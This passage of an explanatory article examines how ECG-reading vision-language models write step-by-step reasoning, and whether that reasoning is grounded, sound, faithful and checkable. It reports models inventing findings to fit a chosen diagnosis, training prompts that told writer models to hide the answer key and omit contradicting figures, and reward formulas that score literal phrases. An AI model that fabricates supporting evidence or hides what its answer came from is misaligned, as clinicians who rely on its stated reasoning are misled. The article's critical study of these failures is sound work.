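# Step-by-step reasoning in medical vision-language models and the checkability of ECG interpretations

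## What an ECG reading involves and what it means to check one

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, usually for ten seconds. Clinicians use it to find rhythm disorders, heart attacks, thickened heart muscle and some abnormal salt levels in the blood. Most ECG machines print an automatic reading next to the tracing, which is preliminary until a clinician confirms or corrects it. In the last few years, researchers have also built vision-language models that read ECGs. These AI models take images and text as input and answer in text. Some write out a fixed series of checks before giving a diagnosis, in much the same order that medical students learn.

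That format looks more trustworthy than a bare label because a clinician can compare the written steps with the tracing. But the diagnosis can be wrong even when every step is true, and invented steps can accompany a correct diagnosis. To see how, the reader needs to know a little about what an ECG shows.

### The tracing

Ten electrodes on the limbs and chest produce twelve leads, each recording the same electrical activity from a different angle. Leads I, II, III, aVR, aVL and aVF record it in the vertical plane, and V1 to V6 record it in the horizontal plane across the chest. Leads II, III and aVF face the underside of the heart (the inferior wall); I, aVL, V5 and V6 face its left side; and V1 to V4 face the front and the wall between the ventricles. Damage to one region should appear in more than one of the leads that face it.

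A normal heartbeat appears on an ECG as a P wave, a QRS complex and a T wave. The P wave is a small bump that appears as activation spreads through the atria, the upper chambers. The QRS complex is the tall, narrow spike that follows when activation reaches the ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the pumping. The T wave is a broader bump that appears as the ventricles recover. The ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave, is normally flat.

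Much of the diagnostic information in an ECG comes from the timing of the waves. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and normally lasts 120 to 200 milliseconds (ms). The QRS complex normally lasts 80 to 100 ms and counts as wide above 120 ms. The QT interval runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so clinicians divide it by the square root of the RR interval, the time in seconds from one beat to the next, to get a corrected value called QTc. A QT interval of 400 ms gives a QTc of 400 ms at 60 beats a minute, but 500 ms at 94 beats a minute, well past the usual limit of 440 ms.

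A standard printout runs at 25 mm per second, with 10 mm of height for each millivolt, so one small square (1 mm) is 40 ms wide and 0.1 mV tall. A large square is five small squares wide. Anyone can count these squares, and a PR interval that spans six small ones lasts 240 ms, which is too long. Two beats four large squares apart are 800 ms apart, a rate of 75 beats a minute. The usual layout shows each lead for only 2.5 seconds, about three beats at that rate, so judging regularity generally requires the longer single-lead strip at the bottom of many printouts.

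### What each check looks for

A reading protocol is a fixed order of checks that every interpretation must follow. In *ECG-R1*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on a protocol they condensed from a clinical handbook. The protocol has five groups of checks, followed by a conclusion.

| Check | What the reader looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality, rate and rhythm | Noise, misplaced electrodes, paper speed; how fast the heart beats and whether a P wave precedes each QRS complex | P, QRS and T all upside down in lead I: someone may have swapped the arm electrodes |
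| Conduction, axis and intervals | Whether the impulse travels at normal speed and in the normal direction | PR interval above 200 ms: first-degree block, a slow passage from atria to ventricles |
| Hypertrophy and voltage | Spikes tall enough to suggest thickened muscle | Depth of the downstroke in V1 plus height of the upstroke in V6 above 35 mm: thickened left ventricle |
| Ischaemia and infarction | Raised or lowered ST segments, deep Q waves (the initial downstroke of the QRS), inverted T waves: signs of muscle that is short of blood or has died | ST segment raised by 1 mm or more in II, III and aVF: infarction of the inferior wall |
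| Electrolytes and QT | The shape of the T wave; the corrected QT interval | Tall, tented T waves: too much potassium in the blood |

The checks depend on one another. When a branch of the heart's conduction system fails (a bundle branch block), the ventricles activate in an abnormal order, which changes the ST segments and T waves even without a shortage of blood to the heart. Someone who skipped the conduction check could mistake those changes for a heart attack. According to Jin and colleagues, GEM, an earlier ECG model, made this mistake on a recording with a right bundle branch block. It reported an inferior infarction that the stored report does not list.

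Each check also has to cover measurements, findings and diagnoses. The software that Oh, Chung and colleagues (2026) built in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* works through these in order. It measures the PR interval in every beat it detects, records the finding "prolonged PR interval" if most intervals exceed 200 ms, and then applies the diagnostic rules. Errors can enter at any of these steps, and a reader has to check them differently, comparing measurements with the ECG tracing and diagnoses with accepted criteria.

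### How a model turns a tracing into text

A vision-language model starts with an encoder, a network that turns the image into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A smaller network, the projector, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the image vectors, the user's question and the text so far. Some ECG models also take the raw signal, meaning the recorded voltages. ECG-R1 has a separate encoder and projector for the image and for the signal, and both pairs feed the same language model. When such a model outputs "PR interval approximately 160 ms", it generates the figure the same way as the words around it, so the figure is an estimate rather than a direct measurement of the tracing.

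A model's reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. In direct answering, the model gives the diagnosis without writing a trace. The trace can influence the answer because the model generates the answer after it. But the architecture also gives the model access to the image vectors when it generates the answer, so the diagnosis can come more or less directly from them, with the trace making no difference.

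### A correct answer, grounding, sound inference and faithfulness

*How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2026) works through a one-sentence reasoning trace that concludes the patient has atrial fibrillation because the RR intervals are irregular. In atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting together, so the P waves disappear and the QRS complexes arrive at intervals with no pattern.

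Xu and colleagues ask two questions about the sentence. The first is whether the beats in this recording are irregularly spaced. This question concerns grounding, the match between the findings written in a reasoning trace and what the recording shows. The second is whether irregular spacing implies atrial fibrillation. This question concerns sound inference. A step is sound when its conclusion follows from the stated findings by accepted clinical criteria. Both questions are separate from whether the final diagnosis is correct and from faithfulness, the degree to which the model's answer depends on the written steps.

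Jin and colleagues print a recording of a normal rhythm with occasional early beats from the atria. Its RR intervals are irregular, but it would be wrong to diagnose atrial fibrillation from that. ECG-R1 avoided this mistake, citing P waves in its trace as the reason to reject atrial fibrillation. The diagnosis requires both a rhythm with no pattern and an absence of P waves.

PTB-XL, a public collection of about 21,800 ECGs, gives a rough idea of how often diagnosing atrial fibrillation from an irregular rhythm alone would be wrong. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020), in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset*, count 1,514 recordings with atrial fibrillation and 772 with sinus arrhythmia, a usually harmless unevenness of the normal rhythm. Someone who diagnosed atrial fibrillation in all of these would be right about two times in three. Including the well over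 a thousand recordings with premature beats would lower that figure further, though some of those patients also have atrial fibrillation.

The same true finding can also lead to the opposite error. On a recording whose stored report is atrial fibrillation with a fast heart rate, GEM cited irregular RR intervals and concluded that the patient had a fast normal rhythm with premature atrial beats. Xu and colleagues describe a related case in which OpenTSLM, a model that takes the signal as numbers, correctly reported inverted T waves but failed to connect them with the diagnosis, a thickened left ventricle.

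A model can also reach the right diagnosis but support it with a false sentence. Some patients with atrial fibrillation also have a complete block between the atria and ventricles, and a backup pacemaker in the heart then keeps the ventricles beating slowly and regularly. If a model output "the RR intervals are irregular, so this is atrial fibrillation" for such a patient, it would be right about the diagnosis but wrong about the intervals. Xu and colleagues found this kind of error with a different diagnosis. They gave a plotted ECG to Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in 2025. It correctly diagnosed a myocardial infarction but cited deep Q waves and "deep QS complexes" (spikes that point entirely downwards), neither of which is in the signal.

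Xu and colleagues interpret this as after-the-fact justification, in which the model chooses a diagnosis and then invents findings to fit it. The invented findings alone don't quite establish that, since a model could misread a wave and then base its diagnosis on the misreading. The order of the text is better evidence, because Claude named the diagnosis before giving the findings, and text a model hasn't yet generated can't have influenced what it has already written. Oh and colleagues suggest why ECG models in particular might do this. In many training sets, another language model wrote the explanations from the diagnosis and the machine's report, typically without access to the signal, so what the ECG model can learn from them is which phrases go with which diagnosis.

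The remaining case, and the hardest to spot, is a diagnosis that follows from the written findings but does not depend on them. For the fast atrial fibrillation that GEM got wrong, ECG-R1 generated a reasoning trace that reported an irregular rhythm at 118 beats a minute and no discernible P waves in any lead, and concluded atrial fibrillation. The rhythm diagnosis agrees with the stored report and follows from the findings. But the image and signal vectors may have been enough to produce it, in which case the model would have given the same answer even if the trace had reported P waves before every beat. The output looks the same whether or not the answer depended on the findings, and only an experiment that alters the trace can distinguish the two. Faithfulness can also vary within a single trace. For instance, the answer might depend on the rhythm step and hardly at all on the one about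 electrolytes.

### Checkability

Checkability, which some authors call auditability, is how readily someone with the ECG can confirm or refute each statement in an interpretation. It varies a great deal between statements about the same recording. For one patient with a thickened left ventricle, ECG-R1's reasoning trace put the R wave (the upstroke of the QRS) in lead aVL at more than 11 mm, which a reader can verify with a ruler in a few seconds. GEM's reading of the same recording described T wave changes "indicative of some form of cardiac stress or ischemia", which is hard to refute from the ECG.

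A false statement can be perfectly checkable. GEM described another recording as having no QRS complexes in lead V1, and one glance disposes of that. For the same recording ECG-R1 gave a normal QTc of about 440 ms, while the stored report lists a prolonged QT interval. A clinician can measure it and find out which is right. (Jin and colleagues themselves list QT estimation among the model's weaknesses.)

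Some statements take more work to check than their length suggests. Confirming "No pathologic Q waves are present in any territory" means looking through the leads one territory at a time. Protocol readings contain many such negatives because ruling things out is part of the protocol. Other statements need information that the tracing lacks. Xu and colleagues could not verify "within normal limits" for some recordings without knowing the patient's age. Thresholds are also more exact than the measurements compared with them. In some of their cases, the software rejected a finding because it measured a QRS duration of, say, 121 ms against a limit of 120 ms, a difference of one fortieth of a small square on the tracing.

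A clinician can check a model's written reasoning against the ECG tracing, but this doesn't show whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. The clinician can't see that computation. Anyone with a ruler could therefore confirm every statement in the reasoning, even if the model reached its diagnosis another way.

For a clinician who has the tracing in hand, how the model arrived at its label often matters little to the care of that patient. A cardiologist who reads "irregular, no P waves" can look at the tracing, agree, and diagnose atrial fibrillation on their own authority, just as a mathematician can verify a proof that began as a lucky guess. If the model's reasoning trace is grounded, it points to features that are really in the ECG, so the cardiologist doesn't have to search for them, and if its inferences are sound, they don't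 have to rebuild the argument.

This argument assumes that the clinician has time to check every statement. Confirming a whole six-part trace takes almost as long as reading the ECG from scratch, so a busy clinician will check a few steps and trust the rest. Faithfulness then matters, because an error in one step is much stronger evidence against the diagnosis if the diagnosis depends on the steps. Claude's infarction diagnosis, for example, was right even though its trace contained invented waves. An unfaithful trace can also omit something the answer depended on, such as a note printed in the margin of the image, so the clinician can't check it.

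Checkability is of little use to a reader who doesn't have the tracing or isn't trained to read it. That reader has to rely on the model's measured accuracy, which depends on what researchers compare its answers with.

### Where the correct answers come from

Most ECG research treats the reference report, the diagnosis text stored with the recording, as the correct diagnosis. For the models discussed so far, most of these reports come from two datasets, which have different origins.

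The larger dataset, *MIMIC-IV-ECG* (Gow, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), contains about 800,000 ten-second recordings from nearly 160,000 patients of the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, made between 2008 and 2019. Cardiologists wrote reports for a little more than 600,000 of them, but the open release includes only identifiers that link to those reports, not their text. The report text it does contain was "generated by the ECG machine", according to MIMIC's documentation, *machine measurements*.

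Papers that use the dataset can blur the difference between machine and cardiologist reports. Xu and colleagues describe their 1,000 MIMIC notes as cardiologist reports, so either they had the separate access given to members of the MIMIC consortium, or the notes were machine-generated. Jin and colleagues used the stored report as the answer key when a language model wrote their training traces, and their grading prompt calls the reference a clinician's interpretation. Yet their instructions for writing the traces cover reports with the warning "Data quality may affect computer interpretation", which a machine prints and a cardiologist has no reason to write. When the reference is machine text, accuracy measures how often a model agrees with older software, and a model that corrects one of the machine's mistakes is marked wrong.

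More human work went into PTB-XL. Wagner and colleagues describe 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients, made between 1989 and 1996, while the version in *ECG-image-database* has 21,799 from 18,869. Cardiologists wrote the initial reports for 67% of the recordings, the recording device produced them for 31%, and the rest had none. A second cardiologist then checked many of the records but could see the first reading, and the project kept no list of which records were checked. Wagner and colleagues are certain that a human validated 73.7% of the records, and they don't claim more than one human validation for any record. They set aside two of the dataset's ten parts, which contain only validated records, for tuning and testing. The reports also include uncertain wording, which Wagner and colleagues converted into likelihoods, such as 15% for "cannot rule out" and 50% for "probably". A model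 that answers "infarction" without qualification in such a case is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

Human reports contain errors too, and so does whatever mixture Xu and colleagues had. When their physicians reviewed the stored notes that the checking software had rejected, they unanimously judged 17% of them wrong. Oh and colleagues guard against such errors by keeping only recordings whose dataset label matches the diagnosis from their own measuring software. This removes many bad labels, but it also removes recordings on which competent readers might differ, so the roughly 6,400 remaining test items are probably clearer than the ECGs seen on an ordinary hospital shift.

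## How a fixed reading sequence is built into a model

ECG-R1 learned to write its six-part readings by imitating 30,000 examples written by DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a general-purpose language model, rather than by cardiologists. For each recording, Jin and colleagues gave DeepSeek the stored report, a list of measurements and a protocol. They then trained ECG-R1 in two rounds. In the first, it learned to reproduce the examples word by word. In the second, it practised on 3,948 of the same cases while a formula scored its attempts. Both rounds used DeepSeek's text as the standard, so what ECG-R1 can learn about reading an ECG depends largely on the information DeepSeek received.

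### Measurements and thresholds

The measurements come from FeatureDB, a program that finds each heartbeat in each lead and measures it by fixed rules. The same recording always gives the same numbers, and training never changes the program. For each lead, it lists 14 quantities beat by beat, including the heart rate, the RR, PR and QT intervals, the height and duration of the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, and some descriptors of the ST segment. Twelve leads therefore give 168 lists. A ten-second recording at 75 beats a minute contains about twelve beats, so one patient's recording produces about 2,000 numbers.

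The protocol comes from the ECG-reading chapter of *ECG from Basics to Essentials*, a 2015 textbook by Stroobandt, Barold and Sinnaeve. Jin and colleagues regrouped the chapter's steps into five phases and gave DeepSeek a threshold for most of the checks.

| Phase | Main thresholds |
|---|---|
| Technical quality, rate and rhythm | Paper speed 25 mm/s, scale 10 mm/mV; normal rate 60–100 beats a minute; P wave in lead II under 0.12 s wide and under 2.5 mm high |
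| Conduction, axis and intervals | Axis (the overall direction of the electrical activity) from −30° to +90°; PR interval 0.12–0.20 s; QRS normal below 0.10 s and wide above 0.12 s |
| Hypertrophy and voltage | Thickened left ventricle if the S wave (the downstroke after the R wave) in V1 plus the R wave in V6 exceeds 35 mm, or the R wave exceeds 15 mm in lead I or 11 mm in aVL; low voltage if QRS is under 5 mm in the limb leads or 10 mm in the chest leads |
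| Ischaemia and infarction | ST segment raised by at least 1 mm in limb leads or 2 mm in chest leads, in neighbouring leads; Q wave wider than 0.03 s or deeper than 0.1 mV |
| Electrolytes and QT | QTc up to 440 ms; tented T waves suggest high potassium; flat T waves followed by U waves (small extra bumps) suggest low potassium |

The sixth step has no thresholds. It draws the conclusion.

Explicit limits make the steps easier to check, but they are simplifications, and none of them varies with age or sex. The Q wave rule requires only one of its two limits to be met, and healthy hearts often produce small, brief Q waves in the left-facing leads, so someone who applied the rule literally would find signs of infarction in people who never had one. The protocol also leaves out some findings, such as ventricular bigeminy, a rhythm in which every second beat is an early one from the ventricles.

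A further instruction requires DeepSeek to go through every group of leads. Another, which Jin and colleagues call differential exclusion, requires it to use both normal and abnormal findings to reject other diagnoses, as in "Narrow QRS rules out VT" (ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm).

### What DeepSeek had to work from

Jin and colleagues print the full data-writing prompt in their appendix. They ask DeepSeek to interpret "the provided ECG image" but supply no image. In the opening lines, they explain that the image is a placeholder, forbid DeepSeek to mention that it is missing, and tell it to "assume that the ECG image and machine measurements are fully available". The measurements are included at the end of the prompt, next to the stored report.

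DeepSeek must use that report "as an answer key" and hide that it did so: "Do NOT mention the existence of the report. Simulate a primary read." A primary read is an interpretation made without an earlier one to consult. The sixth step must match the report, and the final answer must consist of the report's labels. The finished text presents the evidence first and the diagnosis last, although DeepSeek had the diagnosis from the start.

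This matters most for the first step, technical quality. None of the quantities that Jin and colleagues name measures noise, and DeepSeek had no picture to check for it. Its only rule was that if the report warns about data quality, the trace must acknowledge artefacts (disturbances that don't come from the heart) and must not call the quality good. If the report on a noisy recording had no warning, DeepSeek had no basis for mentioning noise but still had to judge the quality.

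ECG-R1 seems to have learned a stock sentence from this. Three of the four sample readings in the paper open with the same sentence, which reports good technical quality, a stable baseline, standard speed and calibration, and no lead reversal. The sentence may still be informative. An ECG machine prints its warning because its software detected a problem, so ECG-R1 could have learned what recordings with warnings look like. "Good technical quality" would then be a prediction that the machine would not have printed a warning, though a clinician will probably take it to mean more than that.

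The remark about speed and calibration has even less basis. Jin and colleagues used plotting software to draw the images from the digital MIMIC recordings, and paper speed was a setting in that software.

The later steps depend on which measurements are available. These include heart rate, PR interval, QRS duration and QTc, so a reasoning trace that gives a PR interval of 160 ms may well be repeating a real measurement. For the QRS complex, the measurements cover only height and duration, not shape. To identify a right bundle branch block, the protocol calls for a pattern in V1 called rSR′, which is a small upstroke, a downstroke, then a second and usually taller upstroke. When the report lists this block, DeepSeek can take the pattern from the protocol and write it into the trace as a finding, without anyone having checked the ECG for it. The finding would usually be right, since most of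 these patients do have the pattern.

The depth and width of Q waves aren't among the named quantities either, so a statement that no lead shows pathologic Q waves may be based only on a report that lists no infarction.

The measurements and the report will sometimes conflict. Suppose FeatureDB measures a PR interval of 210 ms in a recording whose report is "Normal ECG". The protocol classifies this as first-degree block, but DeepSeek's reasoning must align with the report and must not invent or alter facts. The prompt doesn't rank these rules, so it's unclear whether DeepSeek would include the 210 ms in its trace, round it down or leave it out.

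Jin and colleagues consider it a strength that their traces can mention abnormalities the report missed, such as a prolonged QTc. But the final answer may contain only the report's labels, so a trace can describe a prolonged QTc in step five and omit it from the diagnosis. ECG-R1 learns from any such example that a finding in the steps need not affect the answer, which is nearly the opposite of faithfulness.

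The answer key is probably machine-generated, and *ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) also describes MIMIC-IV-ECG's diagnostic statements as device-derived. If so, one program diagnosed the recording, another measured it, and a language model wrote up the result as a clinician's reading, without any clinician taking part.

### The argument for writing traces this way

Explaining a known answer is a normal way to teach. Textbook authors choose a tracing with an established diagnosis and explain its signs to the student. Having cardiologists write 30,000 six-part readings would also be very expensive, and Jin and colleagues wanted accurate training text without that cost.

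They compare their method mainly with the one behind GEM, the earlier ECG model that mistook a conduction block for an infarction. Lan and colleagues, who built GEM in 2025, also had a language model write explanations from diagnosis labels and measured features, but without a protocol. (Two of GEM's authors, Xiang Lan and Shenda Hong, also worked on ECG-R1, so the criticism comes partly from the people who made the earlier data.)

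Jin and colleagues find three faults in GEM's training text. It contains basic medical errors, such as confusing low voltage in the limb leads with the voltage criteria for a thickened ventricle. It tends to cover only what the report mentions, so it often omits the intervals, the axis or the distinction between ischaemia and infarction. It is also based closely on the given labels, so it rarely includes anything the report left out. Jin and colleagues address these faults by tying each step to measured features and explicit thresholds, and by requiring the writer to rule out alternatives. A language model with "SV1 + RV6 > 35 mm" in its prompt doesn't have to rely on its general training for the criterion, which may have included a wrong version.

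The protocol seems to address the first two faults well. It is the main addition in ECG-R1's recipe, since both recipes supply measured features, and a list of compulsory checks with limits attached should reduce both errors and omissions. It addresses the third fault less well, because DeepSeek still works from an answer key. As evidence that the new traces are better, Jin and colleagues offer a side-by-side example and the higher scores of a model trained on them. Neither is a comparison of the 30,000 traces with the recordings they describe.

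The researchers could instead withhold the report from DeepSeek, have it reach a diagnosis from the measurements and the protocol alone, and keep only the traces whose conclusion matched the report. The steps in those traces would at least have been enough for one model to reach the answer. But this would discard the hard cases, including every diagnosis that depends on a wave shape FeatureDB doesn't describe, leaving mostly easy ECGs for training.

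### Learning to imitate the traces

ECG-R1 starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model with about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Jin and colleagues added a signal encoder from an earlier ECG model, then fine-tuned the combined model by training it further on specialised examples.

In each example, the model receives a recording and the first part of the target text, and training raises the probability it assigns to the next word. After "The PR interval is within normal limits at approximately", the correct next word might be "160". This training ignores the distance between numbers. If the model assigns a high probability to "260" instead of "160", the penalty is the same as if it had assigned that probability to "170". Jin and colleagues attribute ECG-R1's trouble with QT intervals to uneven numerical supervision in the training text, and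 they suggest adding a term that penalises larger numerical errors more.

The protocol traces made up only about one in forty of the fine-tuning examples, though a larger share of the words because each trace is so long. Jin and colleagues added ECGInstruct, a public collection of about 1.2 million shorter examples, to their own data. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) had assembled that collection for a model called PULSE, described in *Teaching multimodal LLMs to comprehend 12-lead electrocardiographic images*.

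Jin and colleagues kept both encoders fixed and adjusted only the projectors and the language model. Training on traces could therefore change how ECG-R1 uses the vectors it gets, but not what the encoders pick up. If the image encoder loses a 1 mm shift in the ST segment, the model can recover it only from the signal. (Liu and colleagues, by contrast, trained PULSE's image encoder along with the rest.)

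Half the time, they also withheld either the image or the signal, so that ECG-R1 would work with whichever one a hospital has. The target text stayed the same, so in about a quarter of its training on the traces, ECG-R1 was learning to write that the paper speed is standard when its only input was a series of voltages.

### Scoring the steps

The second round uses reinforcement learning, which replaces imitation with trial and error. ECG-R1 generates several complete readings of the same recording, a formula scores each one, and training makes the readings that score above the group's average more likely. The formula is a sum of three parts:

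Total reward = format + diagnosis overlap + average evidence score

The format score is 1 if the model writes anything in its reasoning block and 0 otherwise. Diagnosis overlap is the number of labels that the answer and the report share, divided by the number of different labels in the two together. For the evidence score, DeepSeek copied up to three short phrases that bear on the diagnosis from each step of each reference trace. A step's score is the share of those phrases that appear in the matching step of ECG-R1's reading, and the evidence score is the average across the six steps. Jin and colleagues set the evidence score's adjustable weight to 1.

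Suppose ECG-R1 includes every key phrase in four of the steps, two out of three in the conduction step and one out of three in the ischaemia step. The step scores are 1, 2/3, 1, 1/3, 1 and 1, which average 0.83. Suppose also that the report lists three diagnoses and ECG-R1 gives two of them and nothing else. The overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. With 1 for format, the total is 2.5 out of 3. Adding a wrong diagnosis would lower the overlap to 2/4 and the total to 2.33.

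The evidence score, which Jin and colleagues describe as encouraging "verifiable reasoning at each step", is calculated using labels from the report and phrases from DeepSeek's text, without reference to the recording. If DeepSeek wrote "rSR′ pattern" for a patient whose V1 looks different, ECG-R1 scores higher by repeating the phrase than by describing what V1 shows.

The matching is also literal. Apart from simple clean-up such as ignoring capital letters, a phrase counts only if it appears exactly as DeepSeek wrote it. A reading that contains "the axis points to the left" gets no credit for "left axis deviation". If the key phrase is "atrial fibrillation", a step that concludes "this rules out atrial fibrillation" gets full credit because it contains the phrase. The diagnosis overlap would still penalise a wrong final label, but the evidence score alone doesn't distinguish a finding from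 its denial. This matters more here than elsewhere because the protocol makes the model name so many conditions to exclude them.

A smaller problem is that the formula leaves some step scores undefined. Jin and colleagues instruct DeepSeek to return an empty list when a step contains no suitable phrase, which must happen often with normal recordings. The step score would then be zero divided by zero, and they give no value for that case.

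The evidence score is calculated step by step, but training adjusts every word in a reading according to the same total. If a reading has an excellent rhythm step and a poor ischaemia step, and its total is above the group's average, training makes both steps more likely. Over many readings, training should still favour the good steps because they raise the total wherever they occur, but the feedback on any one step is noisy. The format part of the total probably contributes very little, because nearly every reading will contain some reasoning by this stage, and a point that every reading receives cancels out when training compares each total with the average.

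When Jin and colleagues also tried leaving out the evidence score, ECG-R1's readings became progressively shorter during training. They suggest this happened because a "shorter answer yields comparable reward". Rewarding only the format and the diagnosis therefore did not preserve the full written protocol. Much of the text may contribute little to the diagnosis, or the model may have dropped padding and kept the steps it needed. Output length alone can't distinguish these explanations.

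Jin and colleagues chose their 3,948 training recordings by taking up to ten for each of the 500 most common report texts. They acknowledge that this concentrates the training on frequent findings and that rare but important conditions need their own data.

### How other ECG models got their explanations

Like ECG-R1, the models PULSE, GEM, ECG-LLM and CAMEL each learned from explanations that another model wrote with the diagnosis in its prompt. Velingker, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) built CAMEL to forecast rhythm disorders as well as to interpret ECGs. The training methods differ in what else the model writing the explanations received.

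| Model | Writer | What the writer received | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PULSE | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Stored reports and diagnoses | Most of 1.2 million short tasks and reports |
| GEM | A general-purpose language model | Diagnosis labels and measurements | Free-form explanations |
| CAMEL | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | Diagnosis and selected measurements | About 420,000 conversations |
| ECG-LLM | GPT-OSS-20B | A text record of measurements, reports and, for some patients, heart scans | About 4.6 million questions and answers |
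| ECG-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Report, measurements and protocol | 30,000 six-part traces |

PULSE's training data was built with the least use of the ECG signal itself. Liu and colleagues had Llama turn reports into multiple-choice questions, fill-in-the-blank exercises, open questions and full reports, covering basic features, rhythm, wave shapes and diagnosis. They set no fixed order of checks. A second language model then scored the results for relevance, clarity and whether the question had an answer, and human experts reviewed the low-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues state that this second model filtered out poor examples but did not establish whether the content was correct. About 800,000 of the examples come from MIMIC-IV-ECG, so its machine reports also strongly influence PULSE.

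Liu and colleagues printed details such as the heart rate or an axis deviation at the top of some of PULSE's images to make them look like hospital printouts. A model can therefore answer a question about the axis by reading the header. In one of their tests, they noticed that GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, reported a left axis deviation from the printed number without analysing the waves.

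Selivanov and colleagues also used parts of ECGInstruct to train ECG-LLM, and Velingker and colleagues fine-tuned CAMEL on it for some of their tests. Counting PULSE and ECG-R1, four models have been trained on some of the same machine-written text, so their agreement about a recording is weaker evidence than agreement between four independent readers.

Velingker and colleagues gave measurements a larger role. Before CAMEL learned to write explanations, they trained it on about 30 million questions about quantities that software had measured, such as the QRS duration of the fourth beat or which of three leads has the widest QRS. They added the conversations afterwards. This order may have helped. On 2,000 measurements from a dataset that CAMEL had not trained on, its average error was about a third of GEM's (109 against 304, combining milliseconds, beats per minute and voltages). The two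 models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the measurement questions, but it is consistent with Jin and colleagues' view that ECG-R1 needs more numerical supervision.

The researchers built the conversations starting from the diagnosis. They used the manual of a commercial ECG program to find which measurements matter for each condition, then gave Gemini those measurements and the diagnosis. The first 20,000 conversations follow GEM's approach. For the other 400,000, Gemini had to reproduce every value exactly and reason before concluding, but it was also told, "Do not cite statistics that contradict the diagnosis."

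That resolves the conflict ECG-R1's prompt leaves open, but it does so badly. If the software measures a PR interval of 210 ms and the stored diagnosis is a normal ECG, the conversation omits the PR interval. Every number in the explanation can be correct, and a reader who checks each statement against the tracing would find no error, even though the selection is one-sided. ECG-R1's compulsory protocol requires its traces to address the PR interval every time, so an omission would at least be visible.

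Gemini also had to present all this as "human visual analysis only", with no reference to software. One of the published examples supports a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation with a list of thirteen RR intervals, beginning with 727, 531 and 879 ms. On standard paper, 727 ms is a little over eighteen small squares. Nobody reads an interval to the nearest millisecond by eye, so these numbers must have come from software. CAMEL was trained on such text and produces equally exact figures, so a reader could easily mistake its estimates for measurements.

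ECG-LLM's training method departs furthest from what a reader can check. Selivanov and colleagues wanted a model that could answer questions about the heart's structure from an ECG alone, so for some patients the text record includes results from magnetic resonance imaging or ultrasound. They had GPT-OSS-20B, which never received the waveform, phrase these results as findings that one could infer from the ECG, without mentioning a scan. For about 300,000 of the examples, GPT-OSS-20B also wrote a chain of reasoning from the visible ECG findings to the structural one.

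Training on such pairs is reasonable because ECGs contain some information about the heart's structure that clinicians can't easily see. ECG-LLM detected thickened heart muscle quite well, finding 75% of cases in a test set, and 79% of its positive answers were right. Its answers were weak for other quantities, such as the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute, and Selivanov and colleagues suggest that the ECG carries little signal for some of the quantities they tested. The training text doesn't reflect this difference, because GPT-OSS had to produce plausible reasoning from the ECG to the scan result whether or not the ECG reveals that result. A clinician with only the tracing can't tell which reasoning is valid.

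## Training comparisons: does learning the sequence raise accuracy?

ECG-R1 outscores GEM, but the two models differ in too many ways for that to show whether the reading protocol helped. Jin and colleagues therefore trained two versions of ECG-R1 on the same recordings, with the same architecture and settings. One learned from the protocol-guided traces and the other from GEM's freer explanations. Neither went through reinforcement learning, so only the training text differed.

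### Two kinds of explanation for the same ECGs

Jin and colleagues tested both versions on 2,381 ECGs from GEM's test set. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, the language model that had written the protocol traces, compared each reading with a reference interpretation and scored it on seven measures.

| Measure | Learned from GEM's explanations | Learned from protocol traces |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis accuracy (%) | 74.32 | 79.33 |
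| Clinical diagnostic fidelity (0–100) | 62.98 | 83.51 |
| Evidence-based reasoning (0–100) | 63.44 | 78.08 |
| ECG feature grounding (0–100) | 66.21 | 79.92 |
| Analysis completeness (points per ECG) | 4.13 | 6.36 |
| Analysis relevance (points per ECG) | 3.55 | 4.58 |
| Lead evidence validity (points per ECG) | 3.85 | 5.53 |

For diagnosis accuracy, DeepSeek lists the diagnoses in a reading and gives each one 2 points if it is correct and well supported, 1 if it is mostly correct but lacks detail, and 0 if it is wrong or vague. Anything above 0 counts as correct. ECG-R1's score of 79.33 is the percentage of listed diagnoses that counted as correct, not the percentage of ECGs it read correctly. The rubric has no explicit penalty for leaving a diagnosis out, so the score is closer to how many of the model's diagnoses are right than to how many of the patient's problems the model finds.

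The 5-point gain is probably not due to chance in which test cases were used. Even if each ECG supplied only one diagnosis, that chance would account for about two and a half points either way. The gain could still reflect variation between training runs, which can't be estimated because Jin and colleagues give only one figure for each version.

The version trained on GEM's explanations also scored almost the same as GEM itself, with 74.32 against 74.70 for accuracy and 62.98 against 62.90 for fidelity. By these measures, ECG-R1's newer base model and separate signal pathway did not help, and its lead over GEM seems to come from the training text.

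It's much harder to say which part of the text produced the gain. The protocol traces have a fixed order, explicit thresholds, more findings and stated reasons for rejecting other diagnoses. They also end with a bare list of diagnoses in the stored report's own wording, which a grader can match with a reference more easily than a paragraph of prose. Any of these could have raised accuracy. Shuffling the steps would have tested the order, and training a version on the final list alone would have tested whether the steps mattered. Both versions write explanations, so the comparison can't show whether explaining is better than answering directly.

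One plausible explanation is that the protocol discourages extra diagnoses. A model that has just written "no pathologic Q waves are present" may be less likely to suggest an infarction two sentences later. Jin and colleagues print GEM's and the finished ECG-R1's readings of four recordings. In all four, GEM added a diagnosis that isn't in the stored report, such as an infarction or a thickened ventricle, while ECG-R1 did so in one. These cases are weak evidence for the explanation because there are only four and they were hand-picked.

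### A grader that can't see the ECG

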